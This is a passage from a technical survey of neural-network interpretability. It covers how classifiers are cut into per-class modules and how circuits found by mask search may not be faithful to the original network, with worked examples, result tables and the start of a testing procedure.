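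A Mixture of Decoders layer needs more arithmetic than the MLP it replaces. For GPT-2, it has about eight times as many weights and must score all 21,490 experts for every token before choosing a few. CORTEX runs every weight on every input, so it doesn't reduce computation at inference, and each training step takes 18–24% longer than an ordinary one.

A faster model is not necessarily easier to understand. A router only has to predict which neurons will be active, and it can do this well even if each expert mixes unrelated functions. Models designed with experts can have the same problem. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that standard experts specialise in patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, unlike the experts in their own model, which they trained from scratch to form groups for subjects such as maths and code. Researchers who want to use a converted model's experts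 to explain its behaviour therefore still have to ablate the experts and compare the damage across tasks.

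## Cutting a classifier into one module per class

Software engineers build programs from modules so that they can repair or reuse one part without rewriting the rest. A trained classifier usually has no such parts. An engineer who wants a network that recognises the digits 0 to 9 to recognise the letters A and B as well normally has to train again on both sets of images. *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) proposed cutting a trained classifier with n classes into n modules. Each module takes the same input as the original classifier and determines only whether that input belongs to one class. An engineer could then drop a module, add one from another network, or replace one that performs badly.

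With this method, the researcher assigns each module its role in advance from the list of output labels, rather than having to work out what each group of neurons does after clustering.

### Finding the units for one class

Pan and Rajan worked with small networks that had one to four hidden layers of 49 ReLU units each. Their program makes the module for the digit 3, for example, in three stages:

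1. Find the units the class uses. Run up to 1,000 training images of a 3 through the network. Whenever a unit outputs zero on one of them, delete its connections. Stop when only 10% of the connections into the output layer are left.
2. Restore what is needed to recognise "not 3". After the first stage, the network tends to call every image a 3, because it has lost the units that favour other digits. Run some images of other digits and restore the connections of units that are active on them.
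3. Reduce the output to two choices. Average the weights of the other nine outputs into a single "not 3" output, and merge any units in the last hidden layer that connect only to those nine.

All ten modules run on each image to be classified. If exactly one module accepts the image, the answer is that module's class. If several or none accept it, the answer is the class whose module gives the highest probability.

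In the second stage, greater accuracy comes with less separation between modules. Pan and Rajan measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which Han and colleagues used for sets of neurons. It is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. In one version of the second stage, most pairs of modules had an index below 0.1, but the recombined classifiers had an average accuracy of only 23%. The version they kept restores much more. Its modules have an average index of 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the network, and recombining them loses almost no accuracy.

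The tests covered 16 networks on four sets of small images: digits, letters, clothing and Japanese characters. Recombination reduced accuracy by an average of 0.01 percentage points, but one digit network lost 2.1 points and one letter network gained 3.5.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a classifier has three classes and four units in its only hidden layer. It calculates these scores:

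A = 2h₁ + 2h₄

B = 3h₂ + h₄

C = 3h₃ + h₄

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

To make module A, we first keep h₁ and h₄, the units active on an image of A. On an image of B, this reduced network gives A a score of 2 and the other classes a score of 1, so it misclassifies the image as A. It does the same on an image of C. The second stage therefore restores h₂ and h₃, which brings back the whole network.

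The third stage merges h₂ and h₃ into one unit, m, because neither connects to A. If a silent unit's total input is exactly zero, averaging the incoming weights of h₂ and h₃ gives m an activation of 1 on images of B and C, and 0 on images of A. The "not A" score is 3m + h₄. On an image of A, the A score is 6 and the "not A" score is 1, so the module accepts the image. On an image of B, the scores are 2 and 4, so the module rejects it.

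Making the other two modules in the same way gives these probabilities:

| Image | Module A | Module B | Module C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.996 |

Together the modules label every image correctly, and modules A and B alone make a working two-class classifier.

Suppose we want to tell A from a new class, D, using a module for D cut from a different network. Multiplying all of a network's output weights by 10 leaves its decisions unchanged, so the second network's scores may be on a much larger scale. Say module D gives a typical image of D a score of 50 and an image of A a score of 12. Module A gives the same image of A a score of only 6, so a direct comparison labels it D. Using probabilities instead of scores doesn't solve this, because larger scores lead to more extreme probabilities.

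One remedy comes from Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*. They record the lowest and highest scores that a borrowed module gives to training images of its own class, and rescale its output as

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If module A's scores for its own class range from 4 to 8, and module D's from 40 to 60, the image of A gets 0.5 from module A and −1.4 from module D, so the label is now correct.

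Rescaling can't help if module D misclassifies the image of an A as a D. The second network wasn't trained on any A's, so the units that signal "not D" may not respond to one. If module D gave the image a score of 55, its rescaled score would be 0.75, and the classifier would still output D.

### Reusing modules within and across networks

Pan and Rajan's results show both problems. They first paired modules from the same network and compared each pair with a new network trained on just those two classes. On average, the modules did better by 0.03 points. But the modules for T-shirts and shirts had an accuracy of 52.4%, close to chance, while the new network scored 84.7%. Averaging all the other classes into one output may blur the distinction between a class and its closest neighbour.

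Modules from different networks did worse. Accuracy averaged 5.4 points below a trained network's when digits were paired with letters, and 8.3 points below when digits were paired with Japanese characters. The digit 1 and the letter I look much alike, and their modules were right only 57.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a trained network. A classifier assembled from the ten digit modules and the modules for A and B scored 83.4%, compared with 91.5% for one trained on all twelve classes.

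Pan and Rajan tested module replacement on a digit network they had deliberately weakened by training it with only 500 examples of the digit 5 instead of 6,000. Swapping in a module for 5 from a better network raised the whole classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%. Swaps between ordinary networks helped less. Replacing modules from one-layer networks with modules from four-layer ones raised accuracy in only 10 of 40 cases and lowered it by 0.8 points on average.

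### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional layer applies each kernel across the whole image, so deleting a weight because it is useless at one position would delete it everywhere. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, therefore keep the kernels and record a list of output positions to switch off. They are also more cautious, removing an output only if it is silent on all of the class's examples, while the 2020 method removes a unit that is silent on even one, subject to the 10% limit.

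Pan and Rajan tested nine networks on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Recombining the modules lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, though one CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. For pairs of classes from different datasets, the modules scored 12.1 points below a trained network. They then ran examples of the other class through each module and removed the parts that responded to them, which reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

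The motivating case was Google's photo app, which labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan built a 202-class network with both a person class and a gorilla class, and replaced the gorilla module with one from a better-trained network. Accuracy over all 202 classes rose from 26.0% to 27.2%. This gain is weak evidence that the replacement fixed the original fault, because confusion between two classes has little effect on average accuracy over 202.

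Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step, need two further changes. First, their units commonly use functions such as tanh, whose output is rarely exactly zero, so a program can't just look for units that output zero. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each unit's typical activation on the chosen class with that on the other classes. Second, the repeated steps have to be handled, and the paper gives two ways to do this. The simpler one makes a single reduced set of weights for the whole sequence. The other makes a separate set for each step, and is needed for networks that produce a sequence of outputs, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word.

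In one study, researchers split 60 networks trained on text into modules, for tasks including tagging and translation. In a translation network, each module covers one language pair, so an engineer could add Ukrainian to a system that translates English into French, Italian and German. Recombining a network's modules lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6%. Reusing modules in new combinations lowered it by 2.4% compared with training from scratch, and replacing modules lowered it by 7.2%. Translation quality, measured separately, did not fall on average in any of these tests.

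### Searching for smaller modules

Modules made by Pan and Rajan's methods save little or no computation, because scattered zeros don't make the weight matrices smaller. Qi and colleagues therefore remove whole kernels, which shrinks the matrices.

Their first method, CNNSplitter, treats the choice of kernels as a search problem. One of their networks has 4,224 kernels, so there are 2^4224 possible modules for each class. To make the search manageable, the program ranks the kernels in each layer by how strongly they respond to the class and sorts them into 10 or 100 groups. A string of zeros and ones then records which groups a module keeps. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 such strings for each class, keeps the best half, produces new strings by exchanging sections between pairs, and flips a few entries at random. It repeats this for up to 200 rounds. Each set of ten modules gets the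 score

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × average Jaccard distance

where the Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index. Without the second term, the easiest way to get high accuracy would be to keep every kernel in every module.

GradSplitter, their second method, freezes the network's weights and uses gradient descent to learn an on/off mask over the kernels for each module, much like the masks used to find circuits. It also gives each module a small new output section, called a head, that turns the network's ten scores into one probability. The head is needed because a network reduced to the kernels for one class tends to predict that class for every image. All ten masks and heads train together on the original ten-class task, with a small penalty on the number of kernels kept. Training them together also puts the ten probabilities on a common scale, because it pushes the module for the correct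 class to give the highest one.

The table compares these methods, which all start from a trained network. The last column compares reused modules with a network trained from scratch on the same classes.

| Method | Test data | Accuracy lost on recombination | Kept in each module | Accuracy change on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Rajan, fully connected | Digits, letters, clothing, Japanese characters | 0.01 points | About 66% of connections | +0.03 within a dataset; −5.4 and −8.3 across datasets |
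| Pan and Rajan, convolutional | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 200 ImageNet classes | 1.8 | All kernels | +2.5 within; −7.6 across |
| Imtiaz and colleagues, recurrent | Five text datasets | 0.6 | – | −2.4 |
| CNNSplitter | CIFAR-10, street-number digits (SVHN) | 2.9 | 57% of kernels | – |
| GradSplitter | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.6 | 37% of kernels | −2.5 |

The 66% figure covers only the networks that lost no accuracy. GradSplitter's modules are smaller than CNNSplitter's and lose less accuracy. GradSplitter keeps more kernels than CNNSplitter in the early layers, which detect general features such as edges, and fewer in the later ones.

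A classifier made of smaller modules can need more computation than the original network. One GradSplitter module needs about 47% of the original's arithmetic, so running ten of them takes nearly five times as much. Qi and colleagues found that the modules could still finish sooner than the original when they ran in parallel.

Two other methods have somewhat different aims. SeaM, which its designers call model re-engineering, searches a trained network for the weights that one target task needs and discards the rest, so it produces a single smaller network instead of a full set of modules. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) describes a mask method that encourages modules to resemble each other, so that they form a smaller network when combined. If each module uses 10% of the parameters, two modules that share none need 20% when combined, but two similar ones need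 little more than 10%. This mask method takes too long to train when there are many classes.

### Repairing a weak classifier

Qi and colleagues also used modules to patch classifiers that were bad at recognising a particular class. They made 90 weak networks by using too few layers, stopping training early, or leaving out the usual protections against overfitting. They then replaced each network's score for one class with the rescaled score from a stronger network's module. With GradSplitter modules, the F1 score for that class rose by an average of 11.5 points. F1 combines the share of the class's images that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names the class. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 1.9 points, because the patched networks less often mistook images from those classes for the patched class.

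The benefits varied a lot. For one type of network whose training had stopped early, the F1 score rose from 35 to 77. Accuracy on the remaining classes rose only from 42.7% to 43.5%, so the patched networks were still poor classifiers overall. In several other groups, the patched networks missed more images of the target class than before, and the F1 score rose only because they gave fewer false alarms.

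In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained ten networks on different, unbalanced subsets of the data, cut each one into modules, and built complete classifiers from the best module for each class. On CIFAR-10, one combination scored 86.3%, compared with 81.0% for the best single network. This helps someone who has only the ten finished networks. But the combination draws on ten sets of training data. A network of the same design trained on most of CIFAR-10 scored 89.8% in the researchers' earlier tests, so training on the pooled data is probably still better where the data are available.

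### Training a network to come apart

The remaining two methods are not post-hoc. Modularizing-while-Training (MwT) adds mask generators to the convolutional layers and trains them along with the network. MODA, which Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) present in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, adds no masks but changes what training rewards. As well as the usual classification loss, it has three terms:

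- Affinity: images of the same class should activate similar units.
- Dispersion: images of different classes should activate different units.
- Compactness: each image should produce little activity in total.

The first two use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors. Suppose an image of a cat produces activations of (3, 0) in two units and an image of a dog produces (1, 2). Their similarity is 3/(3 × √5), or about 0.45. If training changes the dog's activations to (0, 2), the similarity falls to zero.

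After training, a unit belongs to a class's module if it is active on at least 90% of that class's training images. An engineer could apply this rule to any trained network, but the small modules come from the special training.

Ngo and colleagues used VGG16 to compare both methods with GradSplitter and Incite, a post-hoc method that alters neurons and observes the effect to estimate what they contribute. They recombined modules into classifiers for many subsets of the classes and compared these with an ordinarily trained network. The sizes and overlaps are for CIFAR-10.

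| Method | Modules formed | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Weights in one module | Weights shared by two modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| GradSplitter | After training | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Incite | After training | 73.8% | 39.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| MwT | During training | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| MODA | During training | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

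MwT's designers retrain each recombined network, but Ngo and colleagues skipped that step to measure the modules themselves, so their results are not a fair measure of MwT in normal use. GradSplitter's drop on CIFAR-100 is more worrying for post-hoc methods, since GradSplitter worked well with ten classes. With 100 classes, the correct module has to outscore 99 others, so small errors in the scale of the modules' outputs are more likely to change the prediction.

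MODA's training takes about 33% longer than ordinary training and lowers the full network's accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, although one ResNet18 network lost 2.4. For someone who already has a trained network, the added time is the whole training run, because they have to train a new network.

Ngo and colleagues also correct mismatched scores in their own way. After replacing one class's score with that of a borrowed module, they add a calibration layer that takes all the scores and learns to adjust them. They train only this layer, for a few passes through the weak network's data. In 40 tests on small weak networks, accuracy on the replaced class rose by an average of 12.0 points, compared with less than 1 point for the same modules with CNNSplitter's method.

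Some of the gain may come from the calibration layer rather than the borrowed module. In networks whose training had stopped early, accuracy on the other classes also rose, by 6.8 points, and these networks could have benefited from any extra training. Adding a calibration layer without replacing a module would separate the two effects.

### Large and overlapping modules

We can trivially decompose any classifier with n classes by making n copies of the whole network and reading one class's score from each. This loses no accuracy, and every module can be "reused", but it doesn't separate anything. We therefore have to judge the accuracy of recombined modules together with their size and overlap.

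Overlap figures are hard to compare because researchers define overlap differently. Ngo and colleagues divide the shared weights by all the weights in the original network, so small modules automatically score low. Pan and Rajan's 2021 index compares each module with the whole network rather than with other modules. Converting the averages in the VGG16 table to a Jaccard index gives roughly 0.89 for GradSplitter, 0.96 for Incite, 0.94 for MwT and 0.35 for MODA. MODA's modules are still the most distinct by this measure, but on average each one shares about half its weights with any other.

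Chance explains only part of this overlap. If two modules each kept a random fraction s of the weights, their expected index would be about s/(2 − s), or 0.42 for modules of GradSplitter's size. The measured value of 0.89 means that different classes need largely the same parts of the network.

The average also hides differences between layers. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with MODA, two modules typically share more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, and less than 0.15% in the last three. The classes use mostly separate weights only near the end of the network, even though training encouraged separation in every layer.

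Ngo and colleagues also tested MODA on two sets of ImageNet classes, 100 chosen at random and 100 dog breeds. Module size depended on the architecture. Each ResNet18 module kept 98–99% of the network's weights. VGG16's modules kept 8–9%, probably in part because most of its weights are in fully connected layers, where MODA can drop single neurons. In both architectures, the recombined classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

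Even a small module would not show that the original network computes its class separately. The studies show that a module is sufficient to recognise its class, but they do not test whether the original network can still recognise the other classes after the module is deleted. With GradSplitter's modules it probably could not, because about 94% of the weights in one module are also in any other.

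Modules chosen by activity may include units that have no effect on the answer. The later stages also add things the original network never had, such as averaged weights, merged units and newly trained heads. MODA's modules come closest to separate mechanisms, but MODA's training created that separation, so they are not evidence about ordinary networks.

### Agreement near the decision boundary, and transformers

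Test accuracy can also miss changes in behaviour, because two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue that the modules should be compared with the original classifier mainly on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input would alter the original's answer.

They measure closeness by the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. An input with scores of 5.1, 5.0 and 1.0 has a margin of 0.1 and is probably close to a boundary. Under their definition, a classifier is decomposable if its modules meet three conditions:

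- The recombined classifier and the original disagree on at most a set share of the low-margin inputs.
- No pair of modules has a Jaccard index above a set limit.
- Every module is smaller than the original by at least a set amount.

The second and third conditions rule out the trivial decomposition.

SAVED learns one mask per class over a trained network whose weights stay fixed. To find training inputs near a decision boundary, it alters an example until the network's prediction changes, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between two versions with different predictions. The masks switch off whole neurons or channels. Masks over individual weights could also preserve the predictions, but the resulting modules tended to overlap heavily.

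Lee and colleagues also give a formula for how far the measured disagreement could be from the true value. The formula uses the total number of test inputs, although the measurement covers only those with low margins. With 10,000 inputs, it gives an uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 200 of them have low margins, applying it to those 200 gives 9.6 points. Researchers who use this test should report how many low-margin inputs they measured.

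Earlier work on per-class cutting covered convolutional and recurrent networks. Lee and colleagues extended it to transformers, applying SAVED to convolutional networks, vision transformers and language transformers. The language transformers largely kept their behaviour near the boundaries, while the vision models often did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks have an intrinsic barrier to decomposition. The text and image tasks may also differ in difficulty or number of classes, so comparing tasks matched on both would test that explanation better.

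These language transformers were classifiers, which sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. A model that generates text also chooses from a fixed set, which is its whole vocabulary. For GPT-2, one module per class would mean 50,257 modules, one for each token. These modules would also fail to isolate most of the abilities a researcher might want to separate, since a skill such as arithmetic or translation affects the scores of many tokens, and each of those tokens is used in many other skills.

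## Testing whether the structure was in the original network

A circuit can misrepresent a trained network even when it uses that network's weights unchanged. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning, and it can make a network with random weights perform a task. So when a mask search finds a small circuit, the structure may come partly from the search.

### Masks on untrained networks

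In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze small image classifiers at random weights and trained only a mask. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, the best masked networks scored 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 photographs they scored 65.4%, compared with 75.4% for the same design with trained weights. The researchers then replaced every weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. This raised the CIFAR-10 score to 72.5% and the digit score to 98.0%, about the same as the 97.7% for the digit classifier with trained weights.

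Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet. They gave every weight a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. A masked Wide ResNet-50 with 20.6 million random weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

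Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of being good, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, masks that kept 30–70% of the weights worked best, and the number of possible masks is largest in that range. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100, but only about 10¹³ ways to keep 10. Small circuits are therefore harder to produce by selection alone, although there are still about 10³³ ways to choose 10 nodes out of 10,000.

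These networks differ from lottery tickets. To find a lottery ticket, a researcher trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values, and trains again. The mask only has to leave a network that learns well. In the experiments on random weights, the remaining weights are not trained afterward, so the mask has to leave a network that already performs the task.

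Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the smallest weights tends to remove those that were moving towards zero during training, so the mask, which records which weights are kept, contains some of what the network learned. When they applied such a mask to a digit classifier's starting weights, the classifier reached nearly 40% accuracy without retraining.

### Why a random network contains so many others

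Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, proved that a wide enough random network contains a close copy of any given small one. Suppose the small network has l layers of d ReLU units, and no layer can make its input vector longer. A random network with 2l layers and a width of about

d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose output differs by less than ε on every input vector of length up to 1. For five layers of 100 units, with ε and δ both 0.01, the random network has to be about 11 times as wide, leaving out a constant factor. An earlier proof required it to be billions of times as wide.

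The proof depends on adding up random numbers. Suppose we want a weight of 0.38 and have six random weights:

0.83, −0.61, 0.55, −0.34, 0.27, −0.12

The single weight closest to the target of 0.38 is 0.27, which is off by 0.11. But if several connections carry the same signal to the same place, their weights add up, and 0.83 − 0.34 − 0.12 = 0.37. A mask that keeps only these three connections is off by 0.01. A different selection, 0.83 − 0.61 + 0.27 − 0.12, also gives 0.37.

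A set of six numbers has 64 subsets, and each extra number doubles the count. If we can add up any subset, we therefore need only on the order of ten random numbers to get within 0.001 of a target, compared with on the order of a thousand if we can use only one of them. A ReLU network needs an extra layer to do this addition for both positive and negative signals, so the random network has twice as many layers as the small one.

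The theorem implies that the same random network contains a subnetwork close to every small network of the given size, including networks that do useless or contradictory things. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task therefore shows that the weights can support the task, but not that the full network performs it.

The theorem proves only that a suitable subset exists, and finding the best one is very hard in general. It also covers only masks over individual weights. A mask over whole units has far fewer switches, about a thousand instead of a million for a connection between two layers of 1,000 units.

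A reader of the replication discussed below objected that even if a search can eventually find a useful subnetwork in random weights, the subnetworks it finds in trained weights can still show what the network learned to do. The objection is fair, so researchers should measure how much better the search does on trained weights than on random ones. Cao and colleagues made this comparison with BERT, and their mask did far better on the trained layers.

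### Drori's replication

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the February 2026 replication mentioned earlier, Jacob Drori trained four two-layer models on simple stories, one dense and three weight-sparse. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence with one name, to choose "him" or "her" after a sentence with two names, and to choose a question mark or a full stop at the end of a sentence.

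The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not describe the models they came from.

The clearest sign came from the nonsense task described earlier, in which the circuit had to predict "is" or "when" instead of a pronoun. A circuit of about 30 nodes succeeded, even though it had to give the target a high probability among all possible next tokens. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit for a similarly simple task would be weak evidence of a mechanism.

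Another circuit left out a step that the original model performs. In the original, one second-layer attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's only remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. In a seven-token prompt, the head passes on only a seventh of the name's signal, but it adds almost no signal from the other tokens. In the original, other value nodes are active on those tokens, so equal attention would mix in their signals.

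Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning:

- A node in the first layer was positive for men's names in the original and negative for women's names in the circuit.
- A node in the second layer's attention tracked the gender of the first name in the circuit. In the original, its value at the last token did not depend on the first name.
- A node in the second layer's MLP separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original.

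The first case may be less serious than the others. If the node is near zero for the other gender both before and after pruning, its value is higher for men's names than for women's in both networks, and only a constant has changed. In the other two cases, the same node in the original network lacks the information that makes it useful in the circuit.

Pruning also found the shortcut described earlier, in which a circuit outputs the opposite gender to that of the second name. Drori pruned one sparse model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits failed on sentences with two names of the same gender, although the original model did almost as well on those sentences as on the pruning task.

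Layer normalisation explained part of the problem, because it amplifies what is left after pruning. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The new circuits handled same-gender sentences better in the wider of two sparse models but worse in the narrower one. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could account for the difference.

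Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method. The results provide little evidence about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. They are also not a direct test of Gao and colleagues' published circuits, because Drori used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, as it gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would take about 100 nodes for the one-name task. The replication is therefore strongest as evidence against choosing a pruning method by how small its circuits are.

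In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition reported similar problems. With many nodes to choose from, a search can switch off important nodes whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires, as q cancelled p in the three-unit example. The researcher recommended random-subset or adversarial ablation instead, and expected this to remove the need to freeze the normalisation. Bushnaq and colleagues' results support the advice but also show that following it can make circuits much larger. Their circuit for "The princess lost her crown" grew from 6 components to 150.

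### Different circuits for the same task

A mask search can also return a different circuit each time. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do indirect object identification (IOI) with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both had 100% accuracy. They found similar pairs for all the other tasks they tried, with overlaps of 5–11%.

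Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several separate mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. But their necessity test makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. An independent second circuit should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

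The researchers also ran 20 searches from different random starting points, without the penalty. Each circuit had about 987 edges. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20. This count understates how similar the circuits are, because it excludes any edge that even one search missed. An edge that each search has a 90% chance of finding has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits, so if there were about 165 such edges, only about 20 of them would be expected to appear in every circuit.

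Chen and colleagues combined circuits, tested smaller subsets, and found a circuit with three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. In Wang and colleagues' account of the task, this head belongs to a group that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The circuit gives the head no queries or keys, so the head can't single out a particular name. The circuit probably succeeds because the repeated name appears twice, so the head lowers its score more than the other name's, whereas GPT-2 mainly reaches the answer by a quite different route.

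When Chen and colleagues banned these three edges, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. They did find one when they used only one of the two name orders, and they take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But with a single order, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could produce it using position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. The result therefore doesn't show that the edges are dispensable for IOI itself.

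Their theoretical explanation is again the subset-sum argument. If a model's answer depends on the sum of many edges' contributions, different sets of edges can produce nearly the same sum, just as two selections of random weights both added up to 0.37. The argument explains why many sufficient circuits exist, but it does not show that the network uses each of them.

Circuits with different edges may also describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using groups of tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training text. The circuits differed between groups, but those found with one group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by the circuits for most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

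To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different circuits that did different things.

### How much circuits vary

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the examples used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated a circuit search using integrated-gradient attribution (EAP-IG) on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. The table shows the average overlap (Jaccard index) between pairs of circuits, along with Chen and colleagues' results for Edge Pruning with different random seeds.

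| Source | What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Random resample of the prompts | 0.56 on average |
| Méloux and colleagues | New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 on average |
| Méloux and colleagues | Prompts reworded | 0.80 on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Random seed, IOI, trained on the right answer | 0.06 for the least similar pair |
| Chen and colleagues | Random seed, IOI, trained to match all of GPT-2's probabilities | 0.34 for the least similar pair |

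Rewording the prompts seems to matter less than resampling, but Méloux and colleagues reworded them for only two of their three tasks, so the averages are not directly comparable. The last two rows suggest that matching the original network's full output distribution limits the search much more than rewarding right answers.

Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, so an edge's importance depends on the prompt. The faster attribution method (EAP) added error, and its scores often varied by more than their average.

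Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On IOI, in a Llama model with one billion parameters, two ways of scoring edges gave circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. However, these circuits disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so the difference between them is weak evidence about how many accurate circuits exist.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of the variation to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope of the task measure. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 1, and from 9 to 10 in the second, where the slope is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, although the activation contributed 9. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change in that step and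 add the results, which gives 9. Their circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

With a better formula, circuits still differed between prompt templates. In GPT-2, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the template. A circuit averaged over several templates may therefore combine mechanisms that the network never uses together. Wu and colleagues did not find strong evidence that weight-sparse training removes this dependence on the template.

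### Simplified models on new inputs

The concern that a simplified network might match the original only on familiar inputs predates this work on sparse circuits. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions along which these vectors varied most.

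With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The four directions seemed to encode whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth. Knowing whether the depth was odd or even was usually enough on familiar patterns.

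A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original except on inputs nested more deeply than those in the training data. On those inputs it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed some of the original's mistakes.

The same problem appeared in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when predicting closing brackets or repeating an earlier name. Simplifying one head that helps copy earlier names reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

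*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a likely reason. In one small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, the two strongest directions were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature could be identified only at chance until at least four directions were kept. A feature can matter to the network's answers and still account for little of the variation in its activations.

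### A test procedure

No single test can show that a circuit or module was in the original network, but each test below can expose a different kind of failure. The first tests need little more than repeated runs, so they are a sensible place to start.

1. Run controls that should fail. Apply the same conversion, with the same settings and number of attempts, to a copy of the network with random weights. Then apply it to the trained network with a nonsense version of the task. For groups based on weights, the matching control is a network with shuffled weights. The warning sign is a control that succeeds with a circuit of about the same size as the real one. If the control succeeds only with a much larger circuit, the size difference shows how far the result depends on what the network learned. Methods that retrain weights need these controls most, since they can learn a nonsense task outright.

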